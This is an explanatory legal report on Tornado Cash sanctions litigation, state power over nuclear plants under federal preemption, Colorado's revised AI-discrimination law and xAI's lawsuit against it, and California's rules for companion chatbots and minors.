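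One willing builder was enough to keep the service running, but the episode shows that a blockchain with no owner can still have chokepoints. The study cannot separate American users from foreign ones, who could lawfully continue using the service, so it does not measure how many people broke the law.

Some users also moved elsewhere. North Korean hackers turned to Sinbad, a service that mixed bitcoin payments. In November 2023 the Treasury blacklisted Sinbad and police seized its website. The authorities could shut Sinbad down because it had operators and servers. By March 2024 blockchain analysts had found the hackers using Tornado Cash again.

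### Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury

Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions. In the trial court, they argued that the sanctions violated their freedom of speech, an argument with roots in the 1990s encryption cases. They lost on that point and appealed only on OFAC's statutory authority. The Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024).

The main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. OFAC therefore had to show that the pools were property, that Tornado Cash was a foreign person or entity, and that it had an interest in the pools. The court decided the case on the first point alone.

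Willett began with the ordinary meaning of property as something a person can own. An owner can use a thing, dispose of it and keep others away from it. Nobody can do any of this with the unalterable pools, and even the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. After *Loper Bright*, the court did not have to accept OFAC's broader reading of the statute.

OFAC's regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that an unalterable program has nobody on the other side. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with money. Willett replied that the owner of a vending machine can unplug it. He also said the pools were a tool that people use rather than a service, because a service involves human effort.

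The Treasury's best argument was that holders of Tornado Cash's own token, TORN, could earn a share of the relayers' fees, which looked like a financial interest in the system. The court replied that those fees came from a separate smart contract that could still be changed, that users did not have to use relayers, and that the Treasury had no evidence of foreigners collecting the fees.

The court's reading of "property" is convincing, but it rewards the wrong behaviour, because developers can protect a program from sanctions by giving up their ability to shut out criminals. The court acknowledged the practical drawbacks of its ruling and left them to Congress. The law firm BCLP notes in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that the ruling may have limited reach, because people still control parts of many similar services. OFAC can still sanction individuals, and the Lazarus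 Group was already on its list.

### Delisting and the prosecution of a developer

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist on 21 March 2025 and then argued that the lawsuit no longer mattered. The trial judge disagreed, and in April he declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them, so it could not simply put the service back on the list. Roman Semenov, one of the developers, remained on the blacklist as an individual.

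Prosecutors had already charged the people who built the service. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. American prosecutors charged Semenov and a third developer, Roman Storm, in 2023. In the summer of 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

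The *Van Loon* ruling did not protect Storm because it concerned whether the pools were property, while he was prosecuted for what he and his colleagues did, including running the website and profiting from the service. The harder question is whether someone who never holds customers' money counts as transmitting it. Storm's lawyers said no, while prosecutors said the law covers moving money for other people, regardless of who holds it along the way.

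Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that the department would not bring new charges of this kind over software that is truly decentralised and never takes custody of users' money. The policy did not undo Storm's conviction, and a later administration can reverse it.

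## Nuclear power: state limits under federal preemption

An American state may refuse new nuclear power stations, but it may not regulate their radiation safety. Courts have struck down state safety rules stricter than the federal ones, and would strike down a ban passed for safety reasons. California instead stopped new reactors on the ground that the cost of dealing with their waste was unknown, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 1983. Later cases have largely been about how far judges should question a state's stated reasons.

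### Who regulates what

Nuclear technology was a federal monopoly until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under federal licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues those licences. It decides whether a reactor is safe, but not whether the electricity is needed or whether the plant will pay for itself. Congress left the regulation of power companies to the states, which had done it for decades. *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin, 2023) lists need, reliability, cost and related concerns as matters for the states. States also keep control of land use.

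One provision of the Act preserves state authority over the generation and sale of nuclear electricity. Another, added in 1959, preserves state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". That wording supports a *purpose test*, under which the same rule can be lawful or unlawful depending on why the state adopted it. The anticommandeering rule, which let New Jersey legalise sports betting, does not help states here, because the Act regulates reactor operators and does not require states to do anything.

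Minnesota set stricter limits than the federal government on radioactive discharges from nuclear plants. A federal appeals court struck them down in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972.

### California's waste condition

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerously radioactive for thousands of years. American utilities stored it in pools beside their reactors, expecting to send it away for reprocessing. Less was reprocessed than they had hoped, and the pools began to fill. By the early 1980s the country had about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel and no permanent place to put it. A reactor with a full pool would eventually have to shut down.

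In 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which cited danger to the state's land and people and would have barred new reactors until a permanent waste disposal method existed. The legislature passed its own law as an alternative, and voters rejected the proposition. Under that law, the state's Energy Commission may not certify a new nuclear plant until it finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level waste. The state determines whether such a technology exists but does not judge its safety.

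Two utilities challenged the law and won in the trial court, but lost on appeal. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), all nine Supreme Court justices voted to uphold it. Justice Byron White, writing for seven of them, first said that federal law would preempt a moratorium based on safety, because Congress had reserved the whole field of nuclear safety for the federal government, apart from a few powers it had expressly given the states. Such a moratorium would also conflict with the NRC's decision that construction could continue while the waste problem remained unsolved.

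The law therefore needed another purpose, and White found one in a report by the state assembly committee that had proposed the law. The committee called the waste disposal problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Without a disposal method, storage costs were unpredictable and reactors might have to close early.

The utilities pointed out that the statute never mentions cost, so even an extremely expensive disposal method would lift the moratorium. White answered that nobody could estimate the cost until the government had chosen a method. The utilities also argued that related California laws were plainly about safety, but White replied that those laws were not before the Court.

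He then gave two reasons for not looking further into motive. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and a state could get the same result by refusing to certify that the public needed each proposed plant. The second reason undermines the purpose test, because asking about a state's motives does little to protect nuclear power if the state can lawfully stop every new reactor on economic grounds.

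White had better evidence on whether the law conflicted with federal policy. An NRC licence allows a utility to build a reactor but does not oblige it to. In 1982 the Senate passed a clause declaring that federal waste legislation satisfied conditions like California's. The House left the clause out, and the bill's House manager said this was to avoid preemption.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but would have let a state refuse reactors for any reason, including fear of a meltdown. He thought Congress had reserved for the federal government only the question of how companies build and run nuclear plants. The NRC does not compare the dangers of a reactor with those of a coal plant, so if states could not, no regulator would. He also noted that a moratorium limits nuclear power equally whatever the legislature's motive.

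Under *Pacific Gas*, states keep a power close to a ban but lose milder powers, the reverse of what happens in most disputes over a banned product. California may refuse a new reactor, but it may not require a thicker containment wall. Justice White wrote that a state rule on how a reactor is built or run would be preempted even if it had nothing to do with safety.

### The Vermont tapes

Vermont Yankee, the state's only nuclear plant, opened in 1972 with a federal licence that ran until 21 March 2012. Entergy, a New Orleans power company, bought it in 2002. Under two Vermont laws passed in 2005 and 2006, the plant could not store newly spent fuel or keep running after 21 March 2012 unless the legislature voted to allow it. If the legislature did nothing, the plant would close, and no court could review the failure to act.

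In January 2010 Entergy disclosed a leak of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, at its Vermont Yankee plant. The NRC concluded that the leak had not harmed public health, and in 2011 it renewed the plant's licence for 20 years. The Vermont Senate had already declined to pass a bill allowing the plant to keep operating. Entergy sued and won, and the Second Circuit upheld its victory in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013).

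Vermont's laws gave economic and environmental reasons, much as California's had. But the trial judge reviewed hours of audiotape from committee meetings and debates. The opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, quotes a committee chair who had just learned that the state could not regulate for safety: "Okay, let's find another word for safety." In another hearing, a member told a colleague that the bill "can only be about economics and aesthetics". A third legislator praised the committee for findings that had been "emasculated and sanitized".

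The judges also found the economic reasons weak. In 1983 California's utilities owned their power stations and could pass rising costs on to customers who had no other supplier. Vermont Yankee sold its output on a regional wholesale market and supplied about a third of the state's electricity. If its prices rose, Vermont's utilities could buy elsewhere. They could also buy more renewable power without closing the plant, and had recently arranged to buy from a nuclear plant in New Hampshire.

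Vermont's stronger argument was that the state might have to pay to look after the waste if Entergy went bankrupt. The court answered that federal rules make owners set money aside for dismantling their plants, but noted that this money may not pay for storing spent fuel. That left part of the risk uncovered, much the same risk that had worried California.

Vermont had also tried contracts. Entergy had agreed to space its storage casks in a certain way, report their temperatures, and not use preemption to challenge the state utility board's authority. The Second Circuit treated the agreement as a way around federal law, though it might look like the tobacco settlement, in which companies consented to limits that the government could not impose. The court's reason was that Vermont had written the safety terms into a statute and made the plant's future depend on them.

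Judge Susan Carney agreed reluctantly. She thought the result came mainly from a phrase in *Pacific Gas* about moratoriums "grounded in safety concerns" and doubted that Congress had intended that result. Two weeks after the ruling, Entergy announced that it would close Vermont Yankee anyway because cheap natural gas had pushed down the price of electricity. The plant shut down at the end of 2014.

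### Uranium mining in Virginia

Virginia has had a moratorium on uranium mining since 1983. A company that wanted to mine the country's largest known deposit, at Coles Hill, argued that the ban was really about processing the ore and the radioactive waste this leaves, called tailings. The safety of both is a federal matter. SCOTUSblog reports that everyone agreed states regulate mining on private land.

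The Supreme Court upheld the mining ban six to three in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), but no opinion won a majority. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two others, warned against searching for hidden motives when a state regulates something Congress left to it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others agreed that the Act does not preempt a mining ban, but did not join his warning about motives. According to The Regulatory Review, the three dissenters thought a state may not regulate mining with the purpose and effect of indirectly controlling processing and tailings.

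Hammond (2019) concluded in *Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted* that the justices had given no clear answer on the role of legislative purpose. Six justices upheld the mining ban without deciding why Virginia had passed it. The purpose test from *Pacific Gas* still applies to power plants.

### Does the test reward careful drafting?

In the Vermont case the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported Entergy, argued that if Vermont won, any state could escape federal law by using "magic words". The Vermont campaign group VPIRG made the opposite complaint in *Second Circuit demands an impossible standard in siding with Entergy Louisiana*, objecting that the judges had relied on remarks about radiation made by legislators, regulators and witnesses.

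Vermont's defeat shows that a state law can be preempted even when its stated reasons are acceptable. The state's lawyers had read *Pacific Gas* and its legislators tried to follow it, but their discussions were recorded. A legislature that took the same advice in private might well have won, especially if its economic reasons fitted the local electricity market. The test does stop some pretexts, but it also makes a law easier to strike down when legislators publicly discuss a nuclear plant's most obvious risk.

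The usual reply is that states do have these powers, so an economic moratorium is not a pretext even if some of its supporters feared radiation. That is right for new plants. It also makes Blackmun's rule the better one, since states would decide whether to build and the NRC would decide how, without courts having to review recordings for legislators' motives. It is less clear that his rule would have saved Vermont's laws, because his opinion was about building new plants and Vermont was trying to close one that the NRC had licensed to keep operating.

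### Lawsuits that survive preemption

States can also affect nuclear companies through damages suits. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated with plutonium in 1974 and died in a car crash days later. Her father sued for her estate, and a jury awarded $505,000 for the contamination and $10 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant and discourage others from doing the same.

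In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp*, decided in January 1984, Kerr-McGee argued that a state that cannot set safety rules cannot punish a company for poor safety either. The Supreme Court rejected this argument five to four. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), the majority relied on the Act's legislative history, which showed that Congress meant to preserve state remedies for injured people.

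This is hard to reconcile with *Pacific Gas*, because a $10 million verdict pressures a company to change how it handles plutonium, much as a regulation would. The majority accepted the tension because Congress had accepted it. Since 1957 federal law had limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents and arranged for compensation beyond its insurance. Those provisions would have made little sense if victims could not sue. Kerr-McGee settled in 1986 for $1.38 million. Two years later Congress barred punitive damages in cases where the federal government would have to cover the company's costs.

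In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Court also let a nuclear worker sue under state law over how her employer treated her after she reported safety violations. It accepted that such suits might influence safety decisions, but considered the effect too indirect for federal law to preempt them. Damages therefore give states some influence over safety, though only after someone has been hurt and persuaded a jury.

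### Plants not built

The moratoriums probably stopped few reactors, because hardly any utilities were trying to build them. Utilities across the country cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. They ordered no more for about three decades. The New York Times ran a story headlined "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban" six days after the *Pacific Gas* ruling, according to *States in Energy Regulation* (1983).

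The evidence from California is mixed. San Diego Gas & Electric gave up its planned Sundesert plant in 1978 after legislators refused to exempt it from the waste condition. The trial judge in *Pacific Gas* found that the two utilities would revive their nuclear plans if the law were struck down. But the utilities told the Supreme Court that they would not build in California until courts struck down most of the state's licensing system for power plants. The condition did not cover reactors already under construction, and four large ones opened in the state between 1983 and 1986.

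States without moratoriums built almost no reactors either. The only reactors ordered since 1973 that have entered service are two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. They were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. The cost of the moratoriums is therefore hard to calculate, because it depends on how many reactors utilities would otherwise have built and at what price.

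A moratorium warns investors before they start building, whereas later opposition can be expensive, as the Shoreham plant on Long Island shows. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate residents safely, and the county and New York State refused to take part in the emergency planning that the NRC required. The plant was finished at a cost of about $6 billion but never ran commercially. The state took over the plant to dismantle it, and local electricity customers paid most of the cost over the following decades.

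### Repeals

Several states have since removed or loosened their limits.

| State | Age of the limit when changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | About 32 years | Repealed its moratorium in 2016 |
| Kentucky | About 33 years | Accepted a plan for storing waste, instead of permanent disposal, in 2017 |
| Montana | 43 years | Dropped its requirement for a statewide vote in 2021 |
| West Virginia | 26 years | Repealed its ban in 2022 |
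| Connecticut | 43 years | Allowed new reactors at its existing plant in 2022 |
| Illinois | 36 years | Allowed small reactors in 2023 and large ones in 2026 |
| New Jersey | About 50 years | Removed a permit condition in April 2026 |

None of these states has a new reactor in service yet. World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026) describes New Jersey's old permit condition as effectively blocking new plants. California's condition has gone unmet for 50 years because the federal government still has no permanent repository for spent fuel. It abandoned its plan for one at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

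The states changed their policies mostly because they needed more electricity. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) cites rising demand, much of it from data centres, along with climate targets and slower federal funding for renewables. Gallup found that 46% of Democrats favoured nuclear power in 2025, up from 34% in 2016. Illinois had already subsidised its existing reactors twice to keep them open while it still barred new ones.

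New Jersey is now seeking at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity, and its regulators have until mid-2028 to approve a project. New York aims for 5 gigawatts by 2040. In spring 2026, all six New England governors, including Vermont's, signed a statement supporting the region's existing nuclear plants and the exploration of new designs.

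## Colorado's AI law: a duty of care replaced by notice and appeal

Colorado's 2024 AI law, the first broad AI statute in any American state, would have required companies to take reasonable care that software used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. The state never banned AI or any type of AI product. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit. Five weeks after xAI sued, before any judge had ruled on whether the law was constitutional, the state replaced the duty of care with rights to notice, explanation and appeal. The 2024 law never took effect, so nobody knows whether it would have reduced discrimination.

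### The 2024 Act

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make a *consequential decision* or play a substantial part in one. Such decisions affect a person's access to education, work, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or government services. The Act placed duties on *developers*, who make the systems, and *deployers*, who use them, such as an employer whose software sorts job applications.

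Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of *algorithmic discrimination*, which the Act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Including impact matters because a system can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. For example, a hiring program that rewards an unbroken work history will tend to give mothers lower scores.

According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, deployers' other duties included a risk-management policy and a yearly *impact assessment*, a written review of what the system does and whom it might harm. Developers had to tell deployers and the public how they dealt with discrimination risks, and had to report known or likely discrimination to the attorney general. A company that did all this was legally presumed to have taken reasonable care.

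### Two delays and a lawsuit

Polis signed the Act with "reservations" about its effect on the industry. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. Polis, Weiser and other leading Democrats had asked legislators to postpone the Act's effective date from 1 February 2026 to January 2027, but a special session in August 2025 moved it only to 30 June 2026 and did not change the Act's content. The 2026 replacement moved the date again, to 1 January 2027.

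xAI filed suit on 9 April 2026. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the judge agreed the same day. The department was acting on an executive order of December 2025 that had told it to challenge state AI laws. Also on 24 April, xAI and Weiser jointly asked the court to pause the case.

On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a request from both sides for a pause. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), he considered whether a pause would harm the parties or the public and whether it would save the court work, but not whether the law was constitutional. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, incorrectly calls the order a temporary restraining order, which would mean that the judge had found an urgent need to stop the law.

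The order bars Weiser from investigating or penalising any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI need not make that request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The order's wording protects every company, although Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes it as an agreement not to enforce the Act against xAI. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

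The replacement law therefore takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the same pause, so companies will have legal duties that the only official with the power to enforce them cannot yet enforce. If Weiser finishes the rules that day, xAI will have until 29 January to file, and the judge will then need time to decide.

Legislators introduced the new bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit probably affected the bill's timing more than its content. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) traces the bill to a working group that Polis had convened the previous autumn, months before xAI sued. But by 9 April, with about a month of the session left, nobody had introduced a bill to amend the Act.

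### The constitutional claims

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six claims under four parts of the Constitution. Colorado has not replied to any of them in court. Its answer was due on 12 June, but the April order suspended every deadline, and Weiser's office declined to comment to Reuters when the Justice Department joined the case. One can only infer the state's likely replies from the Act and from earlier cases.

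xAI's main argument was that Grok's answers are speech, and that the Act would force the company to change them to suit the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It relied on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. The state could reply that the Act was about decisions, not opinions. It applied to Grok only where someone used it to help decide, say, who got a job, and a developer's duty extended only to uses it had intended or agreed to by contract. Discrimination law has always covered decisions that people make in words.

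The duty to publish discrimination risks was harder to defend. The lenient test the Fifth Circuit applied to cigarette warnings covers only factual and uncontroversial statements, and a company's description of bias in its own product may be neither.

xAI also argued in its complaint that the Act regulated business outside Colorado, because it applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. The company is based in California and has no Colorado office. This claim looks weak after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), where the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

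xAI's vagueness claim, under the Due Process Clause, was that terms such as "high-risk" and "historical discrimination" were too unclear to obey. Colorado could point to the attorney general's power to define them by rule. xAI considered that power part of the problem, since the same official would write the definitions and bring the cases.

The equal protection claim was the strongest, and the Justice Department (2026) based its own case on it. Under the Act, using AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" did not count as discrimination. This exemption was narrower than it appears in the complaint, because it covered only systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers for those reasons. Even so, the state was favoring one kind of race-conscious practice over others, which courts now view with great suspicion.

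The department went further, arguing that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems by race and sex until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. If a court accepted that reasoning, the ruling would threaten much more than Colorado's Act. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read federal employment law to prohibit hiring tests that screen out a racial group without a business need, and that rule also gives employers a reason to check test results by race.

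Colorado could have met the narrower objection by deleting the diversity exemption. Instead, it dropped the entire duty of care and the assessments, although no court had objected to either.

### What the 2026 law dropped and kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* rewrites the same part of the state code. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law excludes spreadsheets, spam filters and tools that only summarise information for a human reader.

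| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, yearly | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Any system meant to interact with consumers | Only where it influences a consequential decision |
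| Developer's documents for deployers | Included testing, data governance and discrimination risks | Intended uses, types of training data, limits, instructions |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Main reasons, the AI's contribution and data sources | Plain-language account of the decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
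| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The 2024 Act already had a version of each of the duties that Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) calls new: notice, explanation, correction and review. The state removed the duties that applied before anyone had a complaint.

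The maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation. Colorado counts each affected consumer separately, so a fault that affects 300 people could in theory cost a company $6 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the 60-day grace period does not protect companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it ends for all companies in 2030.

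### One rejected applicant under both laws

Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. The employer's software scores 300 applications, and a recruiter reads only the top 50. She ranks 180th because the software missed one of her certificates and lowered her score for the two years she spent caring for a child.

Under the 2024 Act, the employer would have had to tell her in advance about the software. After rejecting her, it would have had to explain the main reasons, how much the software had contributed and where the data came from. She could have corrected any errors in that data and appealed the decision to a person. The employer would also have had to consider, in its yearly assessment, whether the software disadvantaged women. If it had ignored an obvious risk, the attorney general could have acted without a complaint from an applicant.

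Under the 2026 law, an employer can give the required notice through a prominent link on the application page. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must explain the decision and the part the software played. The applicant can have missing information, such as a certificate, added and can ask for a review, which the employer must provide so far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the result, and may not simply defer to the software. The applicant has no right to have the score itself corrected.

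The new law handles the certificate about as well as the old one did, but it does much less about the penalty for time spent on childcare. Her letter describes one decision, and the bias would show up only in a comparison of many men's and women's scores, which the 2026 law does not require.

Although she could not have sued under either law, she can still sue under ordinary discrimination law. The 2026 law then divides liability between the employer and the software's developer according to fault, and it cancels contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. But she would have to find the evidence of bias herself, without the assessments that a court might have ordered the employer to hand over.

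### The draft rules

The new law leaves much of its detail to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. Weiser's office published a first draft on 11 August 2026. 蕃新聞 reports that this draft offered a low and a high threshold for when software "materially influences" a decision. The October draft chose one of the two. It also kept the presumption from earlier drafts that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output and the decision matched it. The October draft gives companies more ways to rebut that presumption. They can do so, for instance, by proving that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

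Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter who agrees with accurate software will trigger it every time. That is true, but only the company knows how its recruiter reached the decision, so it makes sense for the company to keep the proof. Without the presumption, an employer could avoid the law by having someone glance at each score and approve it.

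The Chamber also opposes a rule requiring companies to name the source of each piece of personal data, such as a particular data broker. It argues that the law requires only categories. The law's phrase, "types, categories, and sources", fits the attorney general's reading at least as well. The Chamber has a stronger objection to giving people their scores, since applicants could use them to work out how a fraud filter operates, but that supports an exception for fraud tools rather than secrecy about hiring scores.

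At a hearing on 26 October, business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants at least a year after the final rules. Weiser's office has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and it cannot pursue even those while the April order lasts.

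Consumer groups think the state has already conceded too much. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, criticises the loss of the testing requirements, the lack of a right for individuals to sue and the exemptions for many industries likely to use such software. Most health-care providers, for example, are largely exempt except in their own hiring and decisions on financial assistance. In October EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, in asking for stronger rules.

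### Whether disclosure is safer in court

xAI has also challenged a law that requires only disclosure. California's AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI publish a high-level summary of the data they used for training. xAI argues that details of its datasets are trade secrets, so forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation, and that the law also compels speech.

A federal judge refused to suspend the California law, and xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in support of the state from the institute, which usually defends free speech against governments. The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, according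 to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

xAI's trade-secret claim depends on how much detail the state requires. Developers do not have to list individual works, so xAI has to show that even a general summary would reveal something valuable.

So far the disclosure law has done better than the duty of care, but the comparison is imperfect because California defended its law, while Colorado's attorney general had publicly criticised his state's Act and agreed to a pause within 15 days. Courts can also block disclosure rules. In November the Ninth Circuit allowed California to make companies report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The blocked reports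 depend more on estimates and judgements about the future than the permitted ones, which cover a company's figures about itself.

On that pattern, Colorado's 2026 law should be easier to defend than the 2024 Act. An employer's statement that it used software to rank applicants is plain fact, whereas a statement about the risk that the software discriminates is a judgement on a politically contested subject. The law is more vulnerable where it requires developers to document their products' harmful uses and risks.

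By 16 November xAI had not filed its request for an injunction. The removal of the duty of care and the diversity exemption eliminated most of what its equal protection claim challenged, so xAI would have to rewrite its complaint around compelled speech and the law's reach beyond Colorado. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expects the law to take effect on 1 January as planned, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions.

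## Companion chatbots and nudification tools: bans on particular AI products

In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill to keep companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots met a standard that companies said none could meet. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and signed a milder one. In 2026 Minnesota banned tools that make fake nude images of real people. A trial judge refused three times to suspend the ban, but an appeals court put it on hold on 2 October while xAI appeals.

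### AB 1064 and the veto

A companion chatbot is an AI program that acts like a friend, a romantic partner or a therapist. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), an official analysis of the vetoed bill, the bill would have covered chatbots that remembered the user's information and preferences, asked emotional questions unprompted, and kept up a continuing conversation about personal matters. It would have excluded chatbots that only handled customer service, research or technical help.

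AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of:

1. encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
2. offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
3. encouraging the child to hurt others or break the law
4. erotic or sexually explicit interaction
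5. putting agreement with the child ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
6. putting engagement ahead of these safeguards

Supporters of the bill pointed to the suicides of two teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had formed a romantic attachment to a character on Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, had spent months talking with ChatGPT. Both families sued, and neither case had reached a verdict when the legislature voted. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, reported that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025 and that more than half used them regularly.

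Technology trade groups objected that no general-purpose chatbot could meet the standard. A language model generates text by probability, so its developer can make harmful replies rare but cannot rule them out. In a hypothetical case where a model encourages disordered eating in one reply out of ten million and teenagers receive 20 million replies a day, the company should expect an average of two such replies a day and would have difficulty arguing that they were unforeseeable. The trade groups also argued that ordinary weight-loss tips could count as encouragement if the child had an eating disorder the company didn't know about. They asked whether the accuracy rule would require a chatbot to tell a seven-year-old the truth about Santa Claus.

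Newsom largely agreed, writing in his veto message that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, which would leave teenagers unprepared for a world full of AI.

The objection to the word "capable" is sound, but the bill would not necessarily have led to a total ban. A chatbot needed all three features to count as a companion, so a company could have offered teenagers a version that kept no memory of them between sessions and never asked how they felt. Most homework help would have remained available. But the bill would have let families sue, and a cautious company might have barred minors rather than rely on a court to agree with its reading of the definition.

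Both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto (60–8 and 31–6), but California's legislators had not overridden one in more than 40 years. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the bill's defeat on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Two weeks after the veto, Character.AI, the company in the Setzer case, announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. This voluntary change, made with lawsuits pending, was roughly what Newsom had feared the bill would force on all companies.

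### SB 243, rule by rule

The legislature passed both the ban and the fallback rule, SB 243, in September 2025, and Tech Policy Press describes them as "dueling proposals". Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October, the day he announced his veto of the ban, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) combines disclosure rules with a few requirements for how the chatbot behaves.

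If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must clearly state that the chatbot is not human. The company must always tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI. It must also show every user a notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

A company may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referrals to a hotline or crisis text line for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish the protocol's details. This rule protects adults as well as children.

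During a continuing conversation, companion chatbots must remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. A child who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening may never see a reminder.

The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them directly to engage in sexual conduct. Newsom's veto message described this as preventing sexually explicit material, but the requirement does not clearly cover written erotic role-play, which AB 1064 would have barred.

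Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. This is the law's strongest provision because users do not have to wait for an agency to act. But a family would still have to prove that the violation caused the injury, which is difficult after a suicide.

SB 243's rules for minors apply only if the company knows a user is a minor, and the law does not require it to find out. From 2027, AB 1064 would have required companies to treat a user as a child unless they had reasonably determined otherwise.

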